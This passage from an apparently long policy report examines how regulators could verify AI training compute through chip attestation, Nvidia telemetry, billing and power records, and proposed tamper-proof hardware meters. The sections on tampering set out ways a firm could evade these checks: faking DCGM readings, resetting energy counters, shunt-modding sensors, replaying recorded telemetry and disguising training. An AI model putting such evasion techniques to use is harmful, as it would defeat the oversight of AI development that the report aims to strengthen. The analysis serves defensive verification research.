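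Ansari's standard for firms and non-state groups is that cheating should cost more than complying. No chip can guarantee that against a state, so the aim there is for any attack to leave evidence that an inspector could later find, as in nuclear inspection. Ansari adds that laboratory attacks do not scale, because opening and altering thousands of chips one at a time would be implausibly expensive even for a state. The more serious threat from a state is a backdoor added to every chip in a production run during design or manufacture. A treaty partner could therefore place little trust in attestations from chips that the other side had made.

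The standard seems right, but TEE.fail weakens the way Ansari matches attacks to adversaries. Its equipment cost a small fraction of the price of one H100, so an ordinary company can now easily afford physical attacks. The deterrents would instead be the number of engineers who would have to do the work and keep it secret, and the fine if one of them talked.

The number of keys a firm needs to fake attestations at scale also depends on the verifier's records. If the verifier records the identity behind every statement, a firm that wants to disguise the work of 20,000 chips needs keys from 2,500 separate servers. If it accepts any valid signature without recording the identity, one stolen key could be enough for all 20,000 chips. Keeping these records takes very little work.

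The comparison with nuclear inspection is weaker once inspectors find a broken seal. Inspectors can weigh the uranium that remains after a diversion, but computation leaves nothing similar to measure. A regulator can infer from the broken seal that a server's reports are unreliable, but not how many operations the server performed. The regulator could instead presume that any server with an unexplained broken seal ran at full speed throughout. For the example firm, which claims 35% utilisation, that would nearly triple the compute attributed to each such server, giving the firm a good reason to protect its seals.

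Tamper evidence is also useless where nobody can inspect the chip. Nuclear inspectors work with the consent of the states they visit, and Ansari describes the equivalent proposals for AI as conceptual or in early negotiation. If someone smuggles a chip into a country that admits no inspectors, the only protection is the chip's own resistance to attack. So the standard suits firms that report to a regulator with a right of entry, but does little for export controls.

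### The mathematics under the signatures

A thief normally has to extract a signing key from the hardware. Someone who could calculate the private key from the public one, which is available in the chip's certificate, wouldn't need to touch the machine. Most attestation signatures today use elliptic curves, for which calculating the public key from the private key is easy but the reverse is supposed to be too slow to be practical. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* reports that Intel's attestation key is of this kind. Intel's TDX signs with a 256-bit curve called P-256, while Nvidia's H100 and AMD's SEV-SNP use a larger one, P-384.

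On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, but said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

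An advisory that the National Security Agency (NSA) issued on 2 December tells operators to look for several types of algorithm, including elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. Outsiders have tried to work out from it which algorithms are weak. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", and that P-384 might work as a stopgap. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, reads the advisory similarly and adds that a reliable source told him P-256 was broken. He warns that cryptographers call an algorithm broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can yet attack a working system.

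Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. The NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384, so the same preference would appear in the new advisory with or without a new attack. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, points out that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm in each family, so an omitted algorithm isn't necessarily insecure. Cloudflare's chief executive, who had a briefing on the discovery, went further than Valsorda and told readers to assume that anything using elliptic curves or RSA, another common type of signature and encryption, is affected (post reproduced in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

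Browser makers' actions may be better evidence than the wording. Chrome plans to stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027, according to *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?* (Petersson, 2026). A verifier should probably treat P-256 as suspect and P-384 as usable for now. That would make the AI chip's statement about its own identity more trustworthy than an Intel host's statement about the software.

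Ansari's argument about scale also would not hold for a mathematical attack. An attacker who opens chips has to pay for each one. Calculating a chip maker's root key might cost a fortune, but doing it once would let the attacker certify any number of fake machines. Checking for duplicate identities wouldn't catch them, because each machine could have a new identity. The verifier would have to compare every identity with the maker's production records.

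### Whether chips already sold can switch

Part of the remedy is possible on existing chips because their firmware can be updated. The H100 derives its Attestation Key from the secret in its fuses, and Nvidia could perhaps release firmware that derives a post-quantum key from the same secret. But the chip would have to sign the new key with its old factory key, so anyone who could forge the old signature could enrol a false replacement. Nvidia would need to enrol the chips before the old signatures can be forged, then keep its own record of the new keys.

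The code in read-only memory can't change. It checks the first piece of firmware with the algorithm Nvidia chose at manufacture, and if someone broke that algorithm, an owner could sign its own firmware and secure boot would accept it. Ansari notes that when an algorithm built into hardware becomes obsolete, the owner has to replace the hardware. Petersson describes the same limit in YubiKeys, small devices for logging in securely. Their firmware is fixed at manufacture, so when researchers found a flaw in 2024, owners who wanted a full fix had to buy new ones. The NSA has warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*).

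Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel is adding post-quantum cryptography to its confidential computing. But data centres keep their chips for years, and Valsorda points out that authentication becomes secure only when a verifier no longer accepts any vulnerable key. Once a regulator stops accepting the old signatures, owners of chips that can't produce new ones will, like owners of A100s, have to prove what they have through sales records and inspections. Signed reports received before then would still be useful evidence, as long as the regulator's own records show when each one arrived.

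## Usage counters and fleet software: what is recorded today

A chip holds some evidence of how hard it has worked, which attestation can't show. Nvidia builds counters and sensors into its data-centre chips so that customers can find slow software, overheating servers and failing parts. Engineers call these routine measurements telemetry. If the readings are accurate and honestly reported, they give a verifier a utilisation figure that doesn't come from the model's specification.

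### What the chip measures

The host reads the measurements through two pieces of Nvidia software. The Nvidia Management Library (NVML) comes with the driver and supplies basic readings, which a command-line tool called nvidia-smi displays. The Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) collects a longer list, by default once a second and at most ten times a second. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI.) Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the readings that its fleet software collects, and Nvidia's *Profiling* defines the ones that describe activity. These matter most for a compute figure:

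| Reading | What it records | Use to a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor activity | Share of clock cycles in which the matrix units were working | The closest thing to utilisation |
| Multiprocessor activity | Share of time the chip's calculating blocks had work, including time spent waiting for memory | How busy the chip looked |
| Memory activity | Share of cycles in which data moved to or from the chip's memory | Helps to distinguish types of work |
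| Link traffic | Bytes sent to other chips and to the host | Whether chips worked together, as in training |
| Power and energy | Watts now, and total energy since the driver last loaded | A separate route to the number of operations |
| Clock speed and temperature | How fast the chip ran, and how hot | Clock speed corrects the activity readings |
| Errors | Memory faults and broken links | May explain idle periods |

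The matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores, multiply grids of numbers. Monfared and colleagues cite analyses in which matrix multiplications made up more than 90% of the floating-point operations in large language models, so a counter on these units covers nearly all the compute a regulator wants to measure.

The activity readings are averages over an interval. Nvidia notes that they don't identify the program or instruction that produced them, so they can show how busy a chip was but not which model it was working on.

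### Why "GPU utilisation" is the wrong percentage

Nvidia-smi and most monitoring dashboards show a figure called "GPU utilisation". *DCGM Metrics*, from Omnia, an open-source toolkit for running computing clusters, defines it as the percentage of time in which one or more kernels (programs running on the chip) were executing. This differs from the utilisation in the hardware formula. An H100 has 132 multiprocessors, the blocks that do its calculating, and a kernel that kept just one of them busy all day would produce a reading of 100%.

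Multiprocessor activity is a better guide than GPU utilisation because it accounts for how many multiprocessors had work. If a kernel uses a fifth of the multiprocessors for a whole minute, GPU utilisation for that minute is 100% and multiprocessor activity is 20%. But Nvidia warns that a multiprocessor counts as active even when all its work is waiting for data from memory. Multiprocessor activity can therefore be high while the chip does little arithmetic.

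Tensor activity leaves out most of this waiting because it counts only the cycles in which the matrix units were working. If a firm like the example developer mistakenly entered a GPU utilisation of 95% into the formula instead of the true 35%, it would report 2.7 × 10^26 operations when it had used 1.0 × 10^26.

### From matrix activity to operations

The counter gives a share of clock cycles, so turning it into operations takes three more numbers:

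operations = A × (f ÷ f_max) × H × t

A is the average tensor activity, H is the chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, f is its average clock speed, f_max is the clock speed its maker assumed when stating H, and t is the time in seconds.

Nvidia's documentation includes an example that can be used to check this method. A test program loads the matrix units of one A100 for ten seconds and prints the operations per second it achieved, while DCGM records the counters.

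1. Tensor activity during the test was about 0.93.
2. The European Commission's figure for the A100's peak is 300 trillion FLOP per second, and 0.93 × 300 trillion = 279 trillion.
3. Over an hour, 279 trillion × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.00 × 10^18 operations.

The program's own count was about 253 trillion operations a second, or 0.91 × 10^18 in an hour, so the estimate is 10% too high. The likely reason is that the steps above left out the clock correction. Chips under heavy load often slow their clocks to stay within a power limit, and an average clock about 9% below the one assumed in the peak figure would account for the whole gap. GPU engine activity, the highest of the available percentages, read 97% in the same test, 13 points above the 84% of peak speed that the chip achieved. The program was designed to keep the matrix units full, and this difference would be much wider in a training run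 at 35% of peak speed.

Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) tested how far clock speed distorts NVML's readings in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*. They ran scientific software and compared the readings with those from Nsight Compute, Nvidia's detailed profiling tool for developers. The raw multiprocessor readings differed from the profiler's by 28 percentage points on average. Correcting for clock speed and for the time when no kernel was running reduced the difference to 2.3 points. Tensor activity readings also appeared to depend on clock speed.

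The 28 points overstate the problem for a verifier, since the profiler averages only over the time when a kernel is running. A total of operations should include idle time, so it needs only the clock correction. The study also reports that these counters run continuously on the H100 and later chips, so they include short bursts of work between readings. But NVML returns only the calculated percentages, and software can't retrieve the raw counts directly.

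Number formats cause a subtler error in compute estimates. An H100 can do 8-bit calculations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the same tensor activity can mean twice as many operations. Nvidia has separate counters for integer, 16-bit and 64-bit matrix work, but not for 8-bit floating-point numbers, which some developers now use in training. A verifier would have to learn the format from the firm or from its software.

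Even an honest record will have gaps. DCGM and Nvidia's developer tools can't use the same counters at once, so engineers pause DCGM to profile a job, and every activity reading on that server is blank until they resume it. On some older chips, DCGM can't read all the counters together and has to sample them in turn. Neither problem looks serious for a two-month run. With the clock correction, an estimate based on a cooperative firm's tensor activity should fall comfortably within the Commission's 30% margin and would easily distinguish 35% utilisation from 70%.

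### Estimating operations from energy

The verifier can also estimate the number of operations from energy use, without the activity counters. It reads the chip's energy total at the start and end of a period and divides the difference by the energy used per operation.

The number of operations estimated from a chip's energy use depends heavily on the energy assumed per operation. Suppose that an H100 used 2 million joules in an hour, an average of about 556 watts, and that a calibration run of the same training software used 1.6 trillionths of a joule per operation. The chip then performed 1.25 × 10^18 operations, or 35% of its peak. Without a calibration run, the verifier might assume the efficiency implied by the chip's data sheet, which is 700 watts for 989 trillion operations a second. That is 0.71 trillionths of a joule per operation, which raises the estimate to 2.8 × 10^18 operations,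 or 79% of the peak.

The ratio varies because a chip uses energy to move data and while waiting, as well as for arithmetic. Wassermann and colleagues monitored 208 H100s on a university cluster for four weeks and found that power draw closely followed multiprocessor activity, with a correlation of 0.95 (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). The correlation for nvidia-smi's GPU utilisation was lower, at 0.79. Since multiprocessor activity includes waiting for memory, power is better evidence that a chip was occupied than of how much it calculated.

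### How accurate the power sensor is

Relying on the chip's energy reading also means trusting its power sensor. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, ran the broadest test of these sensors, on more than 70 Nvidia GPUs, including ten A100s and ten H100s. They wrote a program that switches a chip between high and low power in a regular pattern, and checked how nvidia-smi's readings followed that pattern. For about 20 of the chips, they could also put a separate meter between the power supply and the chip.

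Nvidia's documentation at the time listed power readings as accurate to within 5 watts. Yang and colleagues found that the error was proportional to the power drawn, at roughly 5% in most cases, or up to 35 watts on a chip that draws 700 watts. The cause is probably ordinary variation in the resistors that measure the current. Each chip's error is steady, so comparisons between jobs on the same chip remain reliable. Across thousands of chips, the errors may largely cancel out.

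Timing is a bigger problem because, on the A100 and in one of the H100's reporting modes, each power reading covers only 25 of every 100 milliseconds. In repeated runs of the same 325-millisecond program on an A100, nvidia-smi reported anything from 80 to 200 watts. For a load that repeated every 100 milliseconds, the error in measured energy had a standard deviation of up to 30%. Adding short delays to shift the load relative to the sensor cut this to below 5%.

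*PowerSensor3* (2025) notes the same low rate, about ten new values a second, and describes researchers lengthening their test programs by several orders of magnitude to collect enough samples. A training run is already long enough. Over 67 days the sensor would take tens of millions of readings per chip, and these would cover every phase of the work unless the job repeated almost exactly in step with the sensor. The H100 also has a mode that averages over a full second. So 5% is probably a fair estimate of the error in the energy of a long run, but the uncertainty about energy per operation is many times larger.

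Yang and colleagues tested chips up to the H100, so their figures may not hold for Blackwell.

### Fleet Intelligence

Reading the counters on one server is easy, but a regulator would need readings from 6,250 servers in one place and one format. Nvidia now offers something close to this with its Fleet Intelligence service, which is free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of its data-centre chips. Nvidia first described it in December 2025 as an opt-in service that customers would install themselves, and it is now generally available. By 30 November 2026 it covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to Nvidia. That is still a small share of the total, as Yang and colleagues cite shipments of more than 300,000 H100s in a single quarter of 2023. Nvidia will now require neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the US to use the service.

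The main component is an agent, a small program that runs on each host. Nvidia publishes its source code, so that customers can see what it collects. Nvidia's *Architecture* page and its other guides describe the path that a usage reading takes:

1. The driver reads the chip and passes the values to NVML, and from there to DCGM.
2. The agent collects the values from DCGM, adds information about the host, and judges whether each component is healthy.
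3. Once a minute, by default, the agent exports the data to Nvidia's cloud.
4. The customer views the whole fleet on a dashboard, with alerts for faults or low utilisation.

A verifier could answer many of its questions from the exported data. The data includes each chip's model, serial number and unique identifier, its driver and firmware versions, the server's internet addresses, and almost every reading in the table above, such as tensor activity and energy. The operator can also label each server with a "compute zone", but that label is self-reported. A regulator would see this data only if the customer or Nvidia shared it, and customers may have good reasons to refuse, since a record of activity reveals a lot about a firm's work.

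The daily integrity check, in which the chip attests its firmware, is a separate process.

Coverage depends on the generation of chip.

| Generation | Usage readings | Daily signed firmware check |
|---|---|---|
| Ampere (A100) | The agent's installation check accepts it, but Nvidia's launch announcement leaves it off the list of supported chips | No |
| Hopper (H100) | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | Yes | Yes |
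| Vera Rubin | Yes | Yes |

The example firm's 50,000 H100s could send Nvidia their tensor activity every minute for 67 days. Fleet Intelligence would not check their firmware, although an H100 can attest through Nvidia's confidential-computing software. The service would therefore provide data on utilisation but no evidence that the chips are what the host says they are.

### The chip signs its firmware state, not its usage

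On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, both kinds of data reach Nvidia through the same agent, but the chip signs only the measurements of its firmware and settings.

Nvidia's guides describe no chip signature on usage readings at any point between the driver and the cloud. The code overview in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence Agent* lists one package for attestation and another that exports health data from a database on the host.

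The exported readings have some protection against outsiders. According to Nvidia's *Usage* guide, an operator enrols a server by exchanging an account key for a token, which the agent stores on the host and uses to authorise its exports. The connection must be encrypted, so an outsider can't easily alter readings in transit or submit them under another customer's name. But the token proves only that the data came from someone with that customer's credentials, and in a dispute about a compute figure, the customer is the party under suspicion.

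### What an owner can do to the readings

Monfared and colleagues write that on-device counters "can be reset, forged, or suppressed by a privileged host", meaning one whose operator has full administrator rights. They add that even the H100 has no built-in sealed log, a record that the chip would protect from its owner. Nvidia's documentation shows that some of this tampering would take little effort.

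Resetting the energy total is the simplest way to hide usage. The total counts from the last time the driver loaded, so reloading the driver resets it to zero. By contrast, the chip keeps a permanent count of certain memory errors, which helps owners decide when to retire it. A verifier who takes readings every minute, rather than only at the beginning and end of a run, would notice the energy total fall and could add up the energy recorded between resets.

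Customers can suppress the readings without hacking anything. Nvidia's *Configuration* guide lists settings that turn off the metrics, the machine information or the attestation, and that lengthen the interval between exports from a minute to as long as a day. The guide's example of a customised installation turns off the component that collects the profiling counters, which include tensor activity. Customers may want this for ordinary reasons, such as freeing the counters for their engineers. One command also removes a server from the service. A regulator could require complete data and treat gaps as suspicious, but it would have to write that rule itself, because these are all normal uses of the product.

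Forging the readings takes a little more skill. The agent fetches them from a network address that the operator sets, so an operator could point it to a program that imitates DCGM and returns invented values. The agent is open source, so the operator could also modify and rebuild it. Or the firm could load a modified driver, which the chip's attestation would not reveal. In each case, a Blackwell chip would still pass its daily firmware check.

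The power sensor can also be physically tampered with. It calculates current from the voltage across a small resistor on the board. Yang and colleagues mention that some overclocking enthusiasts short these resistors, a trick known as a "shunt mod". The sensor then registers less current than the chip draws, and the chip runs past its normal power limit. An owner could use the same trick to understate a chip's energy total. This would require soldering on thousands of boards, so a firm that controls the driver would have little reason to do it.

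A verifier should be able to spot crude forgeries from the readings alone. If a firm halved its reported tensor activity and changed nothing else, the figure would no longer fit the power, temperature and memory traffic. Synthetic loads also leave traces. In Nvidia's A100 test, memory activity was zero throughout because the test program hardly touched the memory, and no real training job looks like that. But the firm owns thousands of real chips, so it could record a complete and consistent set of readings from a lighter job and replay them with new dates. Unlike an attestation report, a usage reading contains no nonce, so only its time of arrival at Nvidia ties it to a particular moment.

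A trusted execution environment on the host could vouch for the driver and the agent, but Nvidia's confidential mode turns the performance counters off.

The minute-by-minute exports still have one advantage over a log that the firm keeps for itself, because Nvidia also has a copy. If a firm decided in the third month of a run to report less, it could not edit the data Nvidia had already received. It would have needed to forge the data from the start, on every server, with the knowledge of whoever maintains the monitoring. The exports therefore seem a decent safeguard against a firm that starts cheating partway through a run, but a poor one against a firm that plans to cheat from the start.

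### Telling training from other work

To find out what a chip's operations were for, researchers have tried classifying jobs from their telemetry, without seeing the code or the data.

The best-known result comes from the MIT Supercloud Dataset, a collection of records from a research computing system. Ansari reports that classifiers trained on datasets like this one identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. They used signals from the whole cluster, such as power consumption and network traffic, and from individual machines, such as how busy the processor cores and memory were. A RAND analysis proposes another signal, the share of instructions that multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. Neural networks mostly perform these operations, so a high share suggests AI work.

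When training runs are rare, a classifier that is 95% accurate can still be wrong about most of the jobs it flags. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training runs, and the classifier is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, so only about one flag in six would be correct. A regulator could raise that share by looking only at the largest jobs.

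Distinguishing between kinds of AI work is harder for a compute report. Monfared and colleagues point out that training a language model and running it for users both consist almost entirely of matrix multiplication, so the instruction mix would barely differ. Link traffic might separate them better, since chips that train a model together exchange results constantly. But link traffic would not help distinguish reward-model training from fine-tuning, two activities the Commission treats differently.

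Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against a firm that is trying to fool them, according to Ansari, who rates the method as ready for cooperative clouds but not yet for hostile ones. Accuracy also falls when a developer splits training across several providers. A firm could disguise training by adding useless calculations to change the instruction mix, inserting random pauses to break up the regular rhythm of training steps, or serving customers on the same chips while it trains. Each of these wastes some chip time, but nobody has measured how much. A firm near a threshold might accept a 5% slowdown to hide a run, but few would accept a doubling of the run's cost. Until somebody measures this, a classifier is best used to pick out jobs for an auditor to ask about.

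### Billing records and electricity meters

Some records of chip use are outside the firm's control, and they constrain what its telemetry can plausibly contain.

A cloud company's bill is the most useful of the records kept today. According to Ansari, the data that providers already hold include chip-hours, chip types, the network connections between chips, and the bandwidth a job used. A developer that rents its chips can't edit these records, and the cloud company wants to charge for every hour. Ansari also describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

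Such a warning level is easy to calculate. An H100 running at full speed on 16-bit numbers performs about 3.56 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so reaching 10^26 operations takes at least 28 million chip-hours, and reaching 10^25 takes at least 2.8 million. A customer who has rented fewer H100 hours than a threshold requires can't have crossed it on those chips, unless it trained with 8-bit numbers. A customer who has rented more may have crossed it, depending on utilisation.

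Billing records miss privately owned chips and runs split among several clouds. When the cloud company is itself the reporting firm, its billing records are internal documents, so they aren't independent evidence of how much compute it used.

Electricity use is harder to hide, because large sites already have meters and the supplier has its own reasons to keep them accurate. BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training, an average of 150 kilowatts, according to figures that Ansari cites. The example firm's 50,000 H100s could draw 35 megawatts, not counting their host servers, network equipment and cooling. If the firm had secretly installed 100,000 chips and kept them busy, they alone could draw 70 megawatts, and the supplier's records would show it. Satellite or aerial infrared images can also reveal the heat of an undeclared data centre.

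A site's power meter can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or any other heavy computation, and Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection mistakes one for the other. The meter also measures a whole building, which may house several customers.

Invoices and electricity meters together limit how far a firm can understate its chips and the hours they ran, but neither gives much of a check on utilisation. Suppose the example firm reported its chip count and 67 days correctly but forged its tensor activity as 30% instead of 35%. Its reported total would fall from 1.00 × 10^26 to 0.86 × 10^26, below the Californian threshold, and no invoice or electricity bill would reveal the change.

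## Proposed meters the owner cannot alter, and tests that do without them

A firm can forge its usage readings today because they pass through a host it controls. If the chip kept a running total of its operations, stored it where the host couldn't change it, and signed it together with a verifier's nonce, the usage figure would be about as reliable as the chip's attested identity. Researchers have proposed several ways to build such a meter, and the proposals differ mainly in how much of the chip they change.

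### Protecting the counters that exist

The cheapest design changes only the firmware. The H100 already measures its matrix work and has lasting storage, since it keeps a permanent count of certain memory errors. New firmware from Nvidia could add the activity readings into a running total, ignore host requests to reset it, and sign the total whenever a verifier asks. Ansari cites a RAND analysis with a similar idea, where extra logic would also cap the counters at a maximum set by a licence.

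*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a firmware meter in more detail, but the meter is meant to disable unlicensed chips, not to report usage.

1. A regulator signs a licence that grants one chip a certain amount of use.
2. When the chip starts, or has used up its last allowance, it looks in its own permanent memory for a valid licence that it hasn't used before.
3. It checks that the amount is reasonable (not negative, for example) and adds it to its meter.
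4. While the chip runs, it reduces the meter as clock cycles pass.

The paper proposes counting clock cycles because every AI chip can do so. A chip also probably has several clocks, which it could compare to detect tampering. But a chip can go through as many cycles in an hour of waiting for data as in an hour of arithmetic. A cycle meter would therefore confirm how long the chips ran (N and L in the hardware formula) but not their utilisation (U). It would reveal if the example firm's run had lasted 134 days instead of 67, but not if the firm had claimed 30% utilisation instead of 35%. To check utilisation, the firmware would have to count the cycles in which the matrix units were working.

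The firmware is also a single point of failure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that owners can often turn off secure boot on their hardware, and that makers' updates meant to remove such options have had exploitable flaws. Ansari still suggests protected counters for domestic regulation in the near term, where cloud companies cooperate.

### Thousands of small blocks

A year after writing the firmware design, Petrie (2025) proposed moving the meter into the chip's circuits in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. The new design spreads thousands of independent "security blocks" across the chip. Each block does a small but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data packets, and works only while it has a current licence.

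Every block has its own usage allowance, which starts at zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random nonce, and the chip's owner passes it to the authoriser, who might be a regulator. The authoriser signs a licence for that nonce, and the block checks the signature and raises its allowance. Each operation the block performs lowers the allowance by one. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops and the chip's results become wrong.

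The circuit that checks signatures makes up most of a block and takes about 9,000 logic gates, or just under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

An attacker can sometimes make a single security check pass by disturbing the chip's voltage at the right moment, but would have to do this to thousands of separate circuits that run their checks at random times. Editing the circuits is no easier, because the usual ion-beam tools are too coarse for the smallest features on an AI chip and the security transistors sit right beside the ones that do useful work. Petrie aims to stop a clandestine project with a budget of about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. A state with its own chip laboratories would be harder to stop.

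This design gives the authoriser an upper limit on a chip's use, because the chip can't have exceeded the amount licensed. The example firm needed about 2 × 10^21 operations from each of its 50,000 chips to reach 10^26, so a regulator that had licensed less than that per chip could be sure the firm was under the Californian threshold. But a block that routes packets counts packets, and somebody would have to work out how that count relates to floating-point operations. A chip also loses its unused allowance when it powers off and has to ask for more, so each restart can widen the gap between licensed and actual use.

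A record of actual use would be harder to add. In the main design, each block stores only a public key, so an attacker has no secret to steal, but the block can't sign anything. Petrie suggests, as future work, that blocks could attest to the computations they have allowed, building a log across the chip. The blocks would then need private keys, which attackers would have a reason to extract.

The signatures in Petrie's main design are also a problem because they use elliptic-curve cryptography, which the December 2026 announcements put under suspicion. The public key is part of the circuit, so nobody could replace it after manufacture, and an owner who could forge licences would have unlimited use. Petrie anticipated this and recommends mixing several kinds of block, including some that use no cryptography. One such block would hold 10,000 secret bits that the authoriser also knows, and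 each monthly licence would have to contain 50 of them, chosen at random. After five years, licences would have revealed up to half the bits, so an attacker would still have to guess about 25 of the 50, which would take about a year at one guess a second.

Only the chip maker could build any of this, and a faulty block could disable a customer's chip. Each round of licences requires the chip to send out about 10 kilobytes of random-looking data, which Petrie concedes may worry operators of data centres that keep their machines off the internet. Ansari objects that the blocks lie exposed across the whole chip, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them.

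### A second processor in a sealed box

The other approach leaves the AI chip largely unchanged and adds a small processor to monitor it. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) call this design FlexHEG in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. A sealed enclosure contains the AI chip, its memory and a "guarantee processor", which sits between the chip and the outside world and can read the instructions and data passing in either direction. The guarantee processor uses its own private key to sign statements about what the chip has done. If sensors detect someone opening the enclosure, the system erases the key, and it can also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

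Petrie and Aarne (2025) argue in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that an enclosure used only for verification doesn't need to self-destruct, as long as tampering leaves evidence. They call a guarantee processor on the main data path an "interlock". It can treat the AI chip as a black box, so the verifier needs to trust much less of the chip's closed design. The guarantee processor could be open-source, because it is small and contains no trade secrets.

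A meter the owner cannot alter could go in several places. Building it into the chip gives the best security but takes the longest. Petrie and Aarne prefer the network card, which handles a server's traffic with other servers, because a third party could replace it. Amazon already uses its own network cards as a security boundary. However, chips in the same server exchange data over direct links that bypass the card, so the card would miss that traffic. On an H100, those links carry 900 gigabytes a second, about seven times as much as the route to the network. The card could also read the chip's memory directly, but Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might be able to fake those readings.

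Ansari calls the performance loss from passing all of a chip's traffic through such a processor an open question. For the encryption part, Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that protecting an H100's direct links would take computing power equal to about 3% of the chip's own, protecting its traffic with the host about 0.5%, and protecting all its memory traffic about 11%. They aim to add no more than 1–2% to costs in ordinary use, or 5% if regulations require it. Asad and Grunseid measured a 10–13% loss when training in Blackwell's confidential mode, which suggests that this goal could be hard to meet.

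The enclosure is probably the harder part to build. Some AI chips give off 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the walls without giving an attacker a way in. Chips also fail, and opening the enclosure to repair one defeats its purpose, so a large enclosure would need spare chips inside. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices on sale with the top rating under FIPS-140, the US standard for this kind of protection. All four are specialised security products, and even those might not withstand an attack by a state.

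| Design | What changes | What the owner would have to defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Protected counters | Firmware | Secure boot, or one flaw in the firmware |
| Security blocks | The chip's circuits | Thousands of blocks, without damaging the chip, or the licence signatures |
| Guarantee processor | A second processor and a sealed enclosure | The enclosure, or the data that the processor reads |

### Counting one run across many chips

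A meter on each chip doesn't give the compute for a model, because thousands of chips pass partial results back and forth. Adding up the totals attached to those results would count the same work many times. Petrie and Aarne work through a method that avoids this:

1. Each chip powers off and on again at the start, which clears any results left in its memory.
2. Its interlock creates a new session identifier and sets that session's count to zero.
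3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock attaches its whole log, which lists every session that has contributed so far and the count for each.
4. The receiving interlock adds any sessions that are new to it. For a session already in its log, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back.

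| Step | Chip A's log | Chip B's log |
|---|---|---|
| A calculates | A: 2,000 | empty |
| B receives A's result and calculates | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| A receives B's result | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

Chip A's log adds up to 3,000, which is correct. If each chip kept only one running total, B would have reported 3,000, and A would have added that to its own 2,000 and got 5,000.

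The log is small enough to send every time. An entry takes about 28 bytes, so the log for a cluster of a million chips would be roughly 30 megabytes, and the log for the example firm's 50,000 chips would be about 1.4 megabytes. If a chip keeps calculating while it sends, the interlock adds a fixed allowance to the count and stops the transmission if the chip exceeds that allowance. The resulting error doesn't build up, because the other chips take the highest count rather than adding the counts together.

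A firm could still try to hide compute by doing part of the training elsewhere and bringing in the result disguised as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the interlock record a hash of everything that enters from outside, so that an auditor could later confirm that a given hash belonged to, say, human-written text. Alternatively, the system could accept only data whose hash was published some time earlier. With a three-month delay and a limit of 10^26 operations per run, they estimate that a firm would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 by chaining runs.

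When training ends, the finished model would leave the cluster with a signed certificate. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues describe how the guarantee processors could reduce the detail in it. The first receipts would state how many operations each chip contributed to a result, a second would give the total, and a third would state only that the total was below some limit L. For California's law, L would be 10^26 operations, and the regulator would learn either that the total was below it or that the firm couldn't produce such a certificate.

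However, Petrie and Aarne's method starts by assuming that the interlock has a count of the operations its chip has done. They suggest getting this count from the chip's performance counters, the programs sent to it or its power draw. The enclosure would stop the owner from altering those readings, but it wouldn't make them more accurate. An estimate from power draw would still carry the large uncertainty about energy per operation.

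The log also includes everything a chip has done since it powered on, so its total would include the recomputation that the Commission lets providers leave out. But Petrie and Aarne note that the log may miss work that never leads to a message, such as failed attempts at generating synthetic data. The Commission counts that work, but a chip that produced only discarded samples would never pass its count on.

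To separate these kinds of work, a verifier needs to know what the operations were for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that the firm declare, each time it loads a job, whether it is training or inference and where in memory the model's weights and data will be. Petrie and Aarne would have developers declare every operation, and the guarantee processor would recalculate a random sample. They estimate that the declarations would total 10 kilobytes a second per chip, or a gigabyte a second for 100,000 chips, so the processors would have to share the checking.

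Re-running a firm's declared work may help more than adding sensors. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates how much computing a firm could hide from a power-based check by declaring 16-bit work and secretly doing 8-bit work as well. Re-running the declared work reduced the paper's worst-case figure by about 70%. Replacing general energy assumptions with measurements of real transformer blocks, the repeated units of a language model, reduced it by about another 80%.

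### Saved weights as a history of the run

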